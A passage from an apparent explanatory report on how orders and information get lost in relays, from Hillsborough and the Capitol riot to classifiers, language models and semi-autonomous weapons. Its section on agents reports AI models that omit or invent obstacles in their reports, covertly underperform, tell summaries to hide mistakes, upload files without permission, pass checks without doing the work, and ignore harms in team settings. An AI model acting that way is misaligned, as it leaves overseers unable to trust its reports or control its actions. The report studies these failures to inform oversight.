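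Chief Superintendent David Duckenfield commanded the police from a control box beside the terrace. He had little time to prepare for the role and had never commanded a major football match. The officers in the box could see the pens through the window and the street on their screens, a better view than MacLellan's headquarters ever had. But the IOPC's *The Operation Resolve investigation* reports that they did not tell the officers outside that the pens were unevenly filled, and that officers inside had no idea a crush was building in the street.

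At 14:47 Superintendent Roger Marshall, who was in charge outside, began asking by radio for permission to open the large exit gates beside the turnstiles. He got no reply. A minute later one of these gates, Gate C, was opened, apparently to let a supporter out, and between 130 and 180 people came in before officers closed it. Marshall radioed again that someone could be killed unless the gates were opened. Duckenfield thought it over and said "open the gates".

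A steward opened Gate C for the second time at 14:52:37, and more than 2,000 people are thought to have come through in the next few minutes. The IOPC's *The events of 15 April 1989* casts doubt on the belief, widely held for years, that the steward opened it because of Duckenfield's order, since investigators could not find any officer who had acted on that order. The IOPC's *The second opening of Gate C* adds that nobody directly involved has ever reported hearing an order.

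Officers near the gate had their own plan. The first opening had seemed to ease the crush, and Police Sergeant John Morgan wanted to let in small groups in the same way. He led some supporters to Gate C, which opened about ten seconds later. Morgan said he had not asked for it to open at that moment, and the two stewards gave inconsistent accounts. Investigators could not establish who, if anyone, had authorised the opening.

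Mounted officers briefly kept some control over the people going in. Then, just after 14:54, the outer gates burst open and a much larger crowd ran through. Nobody had told the officers inside that Gate C would open, so none was there to direct people to the side pens. The supporters took the most obvious route, a tunnel marked "standing" that led to the full centre pens. They could not see from inside the tunnel how crowded those pens were.

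Morgan and his colleagues had not told the control box what they were doing, and Duckenfield had not told the officers inside what he had ordered. It is unclear what Duckenfield and his staff knew once Gate C was open. If they saw it on their screens, they could easily have assumed that somebody was carrying out the order. What Duckenfield had ordered did happen, but he could not tell from that whether anyone had received the order or prepared for the result.

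The order also did not specify a gate, a number of people or anyone to manage them once they were inside. Duckenfield told the first public inquiry, under Lord Justice Taylor, that he had hoped officers inside would hear the radio message and use their initiative. Even if somebody sent such a message, he could not count on them hearing it. The IOPC describes radio messages that broke up or that officers could not hear above the crowd.

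A warning might well have worked. Sergeant William Crawford, who was on duty inside, later said that with notice he could have considered having the tunnel closed. Other experienced officers there immediately recognised where the crowd would go. Superintendent Bernard Murray, Duckenfield's deputy in the control box, also acknowledged that he knew people would probably head for the tunnel. The IOPC's *Complaints and conduct matters related to the events of the day* criticises him for giving no instructions about it. Officers kept tight control of the smaller flow through Gate A, which caused no problems, so opening a gate did not have to lead to disaster.

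Communication remained poor after the crush began. Officers beside the pitch thought that supporters escaping from the pens were invading it, and at first pushed them back. The control box called for every available officer, using a procedure intended for public disorder, and asked for a "fleet of ambulances", but did not explain why it needed either. The recipients had to guess the reason, and the ambulance service, which did not know what had happened, did not send a fleet.

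Other failures came earlier. The IOPC quotes an engineer's estimate that the terrace could safely hold 3,089 people under the standards of the time, but about 7,200 people had tickets for it. Duckenfield did not check the turnstile counts before deciding, at around 14:30, not to delay the match. The IOPC thought he would have had a case to answer for gross misconduct if he had still been serving. In 2019 a jury acquitted him of gross negligence manslaughter.

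### Los Angeles: conflicting orders

After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, protests spread across the United States. Most of those in Los Angeles were peaceful, but small groups threw objects at police, and there was looting. The city council commissioned a review, *An Independent Examination of the Los Angeles Police Department 2020 Protest Response* (Chaleff, 2021), which found that commanders had not always known who was in charge.

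Each protest was supposed to have one incident commander, but other senior officers turned up and gave orders without consulting that person. Sometimes they contradicted one another, with one sending a unit to a location and another sending the same unit somewhere else. On at least two occasions, high-ranking officers bypassed the command post and made tactical decisions in the street. They may have thought they would understand more by seeing for themselves. Chaleff concluded that their limited view in the field and their conflicting directions made the confusion worse.

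A second fault stopped information from passing between groups of officers. The police had put undercover officers into the crowds, in what the Los Angeles Times' *‘Chaos in command’* (2021) calls "shadow teams". Some of them identified people committing crimes, but their reporting rules did not let them speak directly to supervisors on the front line. The officers facing the protesters needed this information because their lines moved slowly and they could not pick out the people throwing things. The rule may have had good reasons, such as protecting the undercover officers' identities, but a relay who could speak to both groups would have been useful.

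Some arrest orders already lacked a legal limit when commanders gave them, because the commanders had not asked the city's lawyers which offence to use. Officers arrested people for failing to obey a police order. In California that was a minor infraction, for which police should release a person who shows identification and signs a promise to appear in court. Officers instead took people elsewhere and held them for long periods.

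Chaleff's findings rest partly on interviews with police commanders. His panel included former commanders of the same department, who understood well how it worked and were still highly critical. Chaleff described conflicting orders but did not establish how many people were harmed because of them. He also blamed poor planning, a lack of useful intelligence and the recent departure of many senior officers with crowd experience.

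### The Capitol: orders that came late

When supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, many of the police defending it heard hardly any orders. Staff of two Senate committees, in *Examining the U.S. Capitol Attack* (2021), found that the Capitol Police had no department-wide plan for the day. Radio communication from their leaders was chaotic and sporadic, and many front-line officers said there was none. Capitol Police leaders explained that the officers meant to direct the others had been drawn into fighting the rioters.

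A separate chain of command controlled the District of Columbia National Guard, whose help the Capitol Police had requested. At 15:04 the acting defence secretary, Christopher Miller, approved mobilising the Guard. He later said he had thought this gave the Army secretary, Ryan McCarthy, all the authority he needed to send it. McCarthy thought he needed a plan first, and obtained further approval at about 16:30.

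The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that McCarthy had telephoned the Guard's commander, Major General William Walker, a few minutes later to tell him to go. Walker denied that the call took place and said he received the order at about 17:08. The first Guard soldiers reached the Capitol at about 17:20, almost three hours after the Pentagon received the request. The Senate committees' staff found that the Defense Department and the Guard had conflicting records of when the orders were given, and nobody could explain the whole delay.

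The final report of the House committee that investigated the attack (2022) found no evidence that anyone at the Pentagon had delayed the Guard on purpose. It attributed the delay partly to military procedures and institutional caution. These findings are consistent with a simple failure of communication, in which one man believed he had given an order and another was waiting for it. Asking Walker to confirm that he was on his way would have exposed the problem within minutes.

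### Changing the plan without telling anyone

In three of these cases, people on the spot changed a plan because of what they saw and did not tell those who were relying on it. Wilford decided he needed a second company. Morgan set out to let supporters through Gate C in small groups. Senior officers in Los Angeles arrived at protests and started redirecting the units there. Some of these changes might have been sensible. Morgan was trying to relieve a crush that could have killed people, and by the time MacLellan gave his order, Wilford may have been right that one company would catch few rioters. But a commander can weigh a change of plan against what he knows from elsewhere only if somebody tells him about the change. MacLellan, for example, knew about the meeting down Rossville Street, and the officers in the Hillsborough control box could see the full pens.

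At the Capitol, by contrast, the Guard's commander waited for authority that two of his superiors believed they had already given. Telling front-line officers never to depart from an order would not have helped there, and if anything the commander needed more freedom to act.

Perfect relaying would also have helped more in some cases than in others. At Hillsborough, a short message to the officers inside might have kept people out of the tunnel. At the Capitol, perfect relaying could have saved about half an hour after McCarthy said he had passed on the order, and perhaps more if he and Miller had understood each other at 15:04. In Los Angeles, the units would have received two contradictory orders even if every order had been relayed word for word. The review's solution was a clear chain of command, in which everyone knows who is in charge.

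## When software stands between the facts and the operator

Software now relays much of the information between an event and a decision. Programs detect objects, rank them and describe them in words, and they lose some information at each step. An operator who doubts an alert on a screen can usually check only what the software's designers decided to keep, whereas an officer who doubts a radio message can ask the sender what he saw.

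### What a machine relay throws away

In a hypothetical case, a drone watches the roads around a town for military trucks. In a day its camera records 10,000 vehicles, 50 of them military trucks. Software picks out the vehicles, scores them and sends an operator a list of likely military trucks.

A drone's camera misses whatever is outside its view, under a roof or too small to make out. It may also compress the video to fit the radio link. If the drone keeps the original recording, the operator can later recover the detail lost to compression. But only another sensor or a person on the ground can supply what the camera never recorded.

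A classifier, which is a program that sorts things into categories it has learned from examples, then gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1 for "military truck". It reports the vehicles that score above a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing between two kinds of mistake, as these invented figures show:

| Threshold | Military trucks reported | Military trucks missed | Civilian vehicles reported | Share of reports that are right |
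|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 10 | 100 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 300 | 13% |

A high threshold suits an officer choosing targets, while one who wants to warn a convoy needs a low threshold. The operator may not know which use the threshold was set for. He can find the trucks that scored below it only if the system stores their scores and lets him see them. The list usually omits the classifier's second choice as well. At the lowest threshold, a vehicle that scores 0.55 as a military truck and 0.40 as a school bus is listed only as a military truck.

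Next, software ranks the list. An operator who has time to examine 30 of the 345 vehicles reported at the lowest threshold will look at the top 30, so the ranking works as another threshold, even though the other 315 remain on the system. He may also assume that the list is ordered by probability alone. Software that also ranks by military value can put a doubtful vehicle first because it would be important if it were real.

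A language model might then summarise the list as "numerous military trucks north of the town", which leaves out the times, the scores and the exceptions. The operator can find these details if the summary links to the records behind it and he has time to open them.

Finally, the display turns each report into a symbol. A vehicle that scored 0.91 gets the same red marker as a truck that a soldier saw from ten metres away. The detail lost here is the easiest to recover, since it may be one click away. But people under pressure don't always check, just as the air warfare adviser on Vincennes did not check the altitude on his own console.

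### What a confidence score means

Designers often try to preserve some of the doubt by showing a score beside each alert. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that of all the vehicles given a score of 90 percent, about 90 percent really are military trucks. In symbols, for every score s,

P(truck | score = s) = s

A classifier's raw scores can look like probabilities without behaving like them. Engineers therefore adjust the scores using examples whose true identity they know.

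A classifier can be well calibrated and still be useless. Software that gave every vehicle near the town a score of 0.5 percent would be perfectly calibrated, because 50 in 10,000 are military trucks, but it would not help an operator find them. Scores can also be calibrated on average but misleading under particular conditions. Suppose three-quarters of the 90 percent scores come from daytime video, where 98 percent are correct, and the rest come from night video, where only 66 percent are correct. The average is 90 percent, but an operator who accepts these alerts on the night shift will be wrong about one in three of them.

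Scores can also become badly wrong when operators use the software in a new place. Suppose engineers calibrated the classifier on a test set in which half the vehicles were military trucks. A score of 90 percent there means that the evidence in the image raised the odds of a military truck from 1:1 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 9. If only one vehicle in 100 is a military truck where the drone now flies, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8 percent, but the screen still shows 90 percent.

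An operator who knew both proportions could correct the score with Bayes' rule. The operator can't do this if the images themselves have changed, for example because of snow, dust or a new kind of camouflage. The likelihood ratio is then no longer 9, and nobody knows the new value until engineers test the software on examples from the new conditions. Such examples are hard to collect in a war, because often nobody goes to check what a vehicle was.

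*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In both, the system's automatic tracking and identification had failed. This failure started each chain of mistakes, but the crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed.

### Automation bias

Psychologists divide the mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. An operator makes an error of commission when he accepts what the software reports with too little checking, for example by attacking a school bus because the software labelled it a military truck. He makes an error of omission when he misses something the software did not flag, for example by letting a convoy drive into an ambush because no alert appeared. People can also trust software too little, which researchers call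 algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to test how people respond to advice from AI. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

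After most of their answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained "under these conditions" or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they got advice. When the adviser was an AI, the probability of a change was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that people come to see its limits as they learn more.

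A changed answer may be an improvement, however. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice. Knowing more about AI also seems to have helped people choose which advice to take. Among participants who did badly in practice, about half the changes made by those with the least AI background corrected an error, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most.

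Results from the public only imperfectly predict how soldiers would behave. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias more directly, they looked at the AI's wrong advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

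The cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been properly tested. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the civilians' rates were almost the same (11.7 and 11.4 percent).

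These results are encouraging, but they do not show that military training made the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and the cadets took it three years later. West Point also selects its students, and the participants had volunteered. None of the cadets was tired, frightened or under orders to keep up with a target list. Experience with a reliable system may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiments, participants had no time to get used to an adviser that was nearly always right.

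Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting correct advice. By Kahn and colleagues' measure, both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, although some participants may simply have been sure of their own answers. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of the harm that rejecting a machine's output can do, saying that the ship's system correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner. This overstates what the system did, because the crew assigned the identity themselves. The altitude data that some of the crew disregarded would be a better example.

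Neither experiment could measure errors of omission, because participants always gave an answer before any advice arrived, and those who got no advice could not revise their answer. So the experiments reveal little about the mistake some staff seem to have made over Minab, when they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Errors of omission may well be harder to prevent, because an operator can examine a wrong alert but cannot tell whether an alert is missing or there was nothing to flag.

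### Language models as relays

Language models now summarise reports, translate them and answer questions about them. Like radio operators, they relay information and can leave out the uncertainty in it. For example, a patrol might report that it saw no civilians at a farm at 06:00. If a model summarises this as "there are no civilians at the farm", it presents one patrol's observation as established fact and omits the time.

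In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the limits on who the finding applied to, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option".

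Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of the summaries did, first after a plain request for a summary and then after a request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
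| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models overgeneralise more. Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why, but they suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may itself have had an effect. A setting that made the models' wording less random cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent. Overall, the summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, so language models do not inevitably overgeneralise.

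Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models' summaries with summaries of the same articles by experts who summarise research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries. But the experts had time to read and were writing for other experts. A tired officer condensing twenty patrol reports at night might do worse than those experts, and perhaps worse than the models.

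Companies have since replaced all ten models. OpenAI, for instance, has moved from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2, so the rates in the table can't be applied to current software. Newer models are not necessarily better at relaying information, since several of those in the study overgeneralised more than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that companies had trained these models on the preferences of human raters, who may favour confident answers.

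Errors can also accumulate when models process one another's output. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times, using 150 texts from each of three collections. The two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were small even then and are now far behind the best models. On news articles, Llama's factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast when the other language was Thai as when it was French.

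One of the news items was about a lorry driver fined by a court after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. By the hundredth round, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

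Numbers soon disappeared from the stories in Frederic Bartlett's experiments, but here the figure of 50,000 survived all 100 rounds. Its meaning did not, because the currency changed and the sum went from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. An officer who checked such a report by comparing its figures with the original would have found a match. A precise number is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a report is intact after software has processed it.

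Nobody would translate a patrol report 100 times, and the distortion was much smaller after one or two rounds. Mohamed and colleagues also reduced it by giving stricter instructions and making the wording less random. Adding a second model to the chain did not solve the problem. It made the distortion slightly worse with French, and with Thai the mixed chain did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone.

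### Agents that report on their own work

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as search engines and databases, and then report what they did. The operator depends on the same system to do the work and to describe it. Suppose an officer asks an agent to search the available records for schools and hospitals near a target. The agent reports that it found none, but doesn't mention that it couldn't open the file of schools. The report is true, but the officer will probably take it to mean that there are no schools nearby.

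In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

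Some agents invent problems, so operators can't assume that agents only leave them out. According to an OpenAI account quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself.

Even a cited source may not protect an operator from false information. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* describes six kinds of incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, including fabricated information and task summaries that contained instructions to conceal mistakes. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without permission so that it could cite them. A reader who followed such a citation would find a document that agreed with the report and might mistake the agent's own upload for independent support.

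Agents can also pass a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. The security company Gray Swan tested how often they do this in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the rate as 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with several other companies' models above 10 percent. If those rates held in ordinary use and each occasion were independent, an agent with 100 opportunities to cheat would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once at the 0.8 percent rate, and a 98 percent chance at the 4.1 percent rate. The lowest rate makes a single report fairly trustworthy, but an office that relies on thousands of reports would still act on some false ones.

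Test results may not carry over to real work, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This does not always make them look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about the tests themselves. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where the absolute rates were wrong.

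Using several agents does not guarantee more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose how to trade lives against money.

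Programs built by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, and when they found that it was missing patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the average gap shrank by 84 percent.

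Scott Snook explained the AWACS crew's silence over Iraq in much the same way. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best results came from putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and having the project manager write down the safety requirements first.

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and the lack of checking explained less of them. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, so its result on one task did not predict its result on the other. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. They also measured what agents did about problems, not whether the agents told a human. But when a team's final report mentions no problems, an operator should not assume that anyone looked for them.

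### When software would improve the picture

People relayed information poorly in many of the cases in earlier sections. Room 1600 kept no recordings, and the analyst's note about the Minab school never reached commanders. Software can store every message word for word, with the time and sender, at almost no cost. Overnight, it can compare thousands of target records with newer photographs and public maps and list the conflicts. It doesn't become less thorough after hundreds of records, and it need not be told what the commander hopes to hear.

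Designers can also avoid some of the losses that summaries cause. In long sessions, Codex used to condense its earlier work repeatedly, and each time it could lose details such as why a repair had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a way to search the earlier material, so the model can look up a requirement or test result missing from its notes. A command post could likewise give its officers a short summary along with a complete, searchable record.

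A rough calculation suggests that software could help even if it makes people careless. In the earlier example, about 130 of 1,000 seven-year-old target records are wrong. If analysts checking by hand find 60 percent of the errors, 52 remain. Software that finds 80 percent leaves 26, and if the analysts then find 60 percent of those, about 10 remain. If the analysts trust the software so much that they find only 10 percent of the errors it misses, about 23 remain, which is still fewer than half as many as with checking by hand.

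The result changes if the software is worse than people think and finds only half the errors. If the analysts then find 10 percent of the rest, nearly 60 remain, which is more than the analysts would have left working without it. The calculation also assumes that analysts find the errors the software missed as easily as any others. They may not, because a building that looks like a barracks in an old photograph can mislead both the software and the analysts.

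Much of the evidence that militaries offer for such software is about speed and staffing. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. This comparison does not show whether 20 people with software notice as many mistakes as 2,000 people without it.

To show a net gain, researchers would need to give trained officers realistic cases to which the researchers know the answers, and randomly assign the officers to work with or without the software. Some cases should contain a wrong output, and others an important fact that the software does not flag. At least some should come from conditions in which engineers have not tested the software. The researchers should count wrong decisions of both kinds, missed threats as well as attacks on civilians. They should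 also test the software alone, to see whether the officers make its decisions worse.

They would also need to track what commanders do with the time they save. If software halves the share of targets that are wrong, but staff use it to approve three times as many targets, the number of wrong strikes rises by half.

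## What an operator controls in a semi-autonomous weapon

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may have only seconds to correct a mistake, whereas an analyst who finds one in a target record can correct it at any time before somebody fires. Once the operator approves a target, software carries out part of the attack, and he may no longer be able to see the target or call the attack off.

### From detection to impact

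NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian military units already use. A pilot steered the drone, which carried no explosive, by hand and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on his monitor meant that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres of a flight.

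In battle, the pilot may see less. Suppose he approves an attack on a parked truck when the drone is 500 metres from it and flying at 20 metres a second. The drone hits the truck 25 seconds later, but enemy jamming cuts the radio link after five.

| Stage | What the pilot sees | Age of the picture | What he can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects the truck | Video with a box around a small shape | Under a second | Everything |
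| Pilot approves the attack | A larger image and a lock signal | Under a second | The target, or whether to attack |
| Drone approaches, link working | Live video | Under a second | He can steer away, if the design lets him take back control |
| Drone approaches, link lost | Nothing new | Up to 20 seconds | Nothing |
| After impact | Nothing, until another drone looks | Perhaps minutes | Only later attacks |

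A person can walk almost 30 metres in 20 seconds, so somebody who was well away from the truck in the last frame could be beside it when the drone arrives. The pilot may also rely on older information that the video does not update, such as another unit's report of enemy trucks or a belief that civilians no longer use the road.

Losing the link can even change what the pilot has approved. If smoke or trees hide the truck for a moment, the software has to find it again, which UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* calls automatic target reacquisition. The software is now looking for something that resembles the truck the pilot chose, so it might pick the wrong one if two similar trucks are parked close together.

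A working link helps only if someone uses it in time. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, a US Navy crew fired at friendly jets after mistaking one for a cruise missile, and the officer in charge gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

### What an approval covers

The pilot near Kyiv approved one object that he could see. An operator can also approve a class of objects, such as armoured vehicles, or whatever the weapon finds in a given area and period. Under the US definition, a weapon that picks its own targets from a class is autonomous, even though a person approved the class.

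An operator who approves an attack on a single object needs to know what it is and what will be near it at impact. If he approves a class of objects, he is approving attacks on things nobody has yet seen, so he needs to know how well the software recognises that class in the local conditions. In a Swedish trial in January 2026, a drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. People had set the mission's limits, and a pilot on standby did not intervene, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The trial showed that a small drone could do this on a test range, but a battlefield also has civilian vehicles, wrecks and decoys.

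An operator who approves attacks in an area for a set period needs to know about everyone who might enter the area before the period ends. The most extreme reported example of such an approval is a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone company Aero Center, says ten drones flew to a chosen area, switched to what he calls "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Nobody had a video feed or any way to recall the drones.

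According to 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, but nobody has published footage of the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed. The bodies are limited evidence that the autonomous drones killed anyone, because other weapons could have killed the soldiers in such a heavily contested area. They also can't show whether the autonomous drones would have spared a civilian.

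### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar and software detect and classify an object, and a crew in a control station supervises the engagement. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the crew's role depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, had urged caution about automatic mode since 1992.

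In the first of the two Patriot accidents during the invasion of Iraq, a battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for one coming directly towards them. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

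The crew had sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and received no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the cockpit instruments did not show, most likely in its power supply. The battery could send queries in an encrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy, as it had been over northern Iraq in 1994. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the encrypted system had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises.

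The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had known more about the surrounding airspace. The Tornado was following the published procedure for returning aircraft, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

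The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known that, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Other people had made many of the decisions behind the shootdown long before the engagement, such as how broad to make the criteria and how to train the crews.

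Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep launchers on standby so that the software could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the reported missile with its own seeker but found and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

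Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, one another's reports made them "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two missiles launched. In this version an officer chose to fire because of wrong information, while in Hawley's the officer started the attack without meaning to. Hawley knew the system well and later assessed the shootdowns for the Army, but he was writing 14 years afterwards. The summary does not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a faster missile. If interference was the cause, it could have misled both batteries, so their agreement may have been false corroboration.

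The Defense Science Board considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Patriot also wrongly shot down two coalition aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so this was roughly one shootdown per 20,000 sorties. But the two shootdowns were 18 percent of the 11 times Patriot fired at a target it had classified as a missile. An operator who trusts the system because it almost never engages friendly aircraft may therefore trust it too much when it prompts him to fire.

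The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley was less optimistic, because people are poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then intervening within a minute. He also thought the Army still had not given crews enough training or time in the job. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents become more likely when developers hear from military operators only during final testing, too late to change the basic design.

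More human control can also make a weapon respond too slowly. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so Hawley thought the order had effectively put Patriot out of action. The Iraqis happened to fire no more missiles.

### Ukrainian drones after the link fails

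In Ukraine, developers have let software control the last stretch of a drone's flight mainly because of jamming. Small attack drones are most likely to lose their radio link near the target. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment describes growing use of drones that can complete an attack after losing the link (24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026)). One pilot said he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance (Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025)).

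Usually, a person still recognises the target. The pilot clicks on it while he has video, and the drone keeps flying towards it if the connection fails. The Kyiv Independent compares this with the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, who serves in a Ukrainian drone unit, told journalists that his unit's drones can lock on, track a target and steer themselves over the final metres, but that the unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the systems in use typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves.

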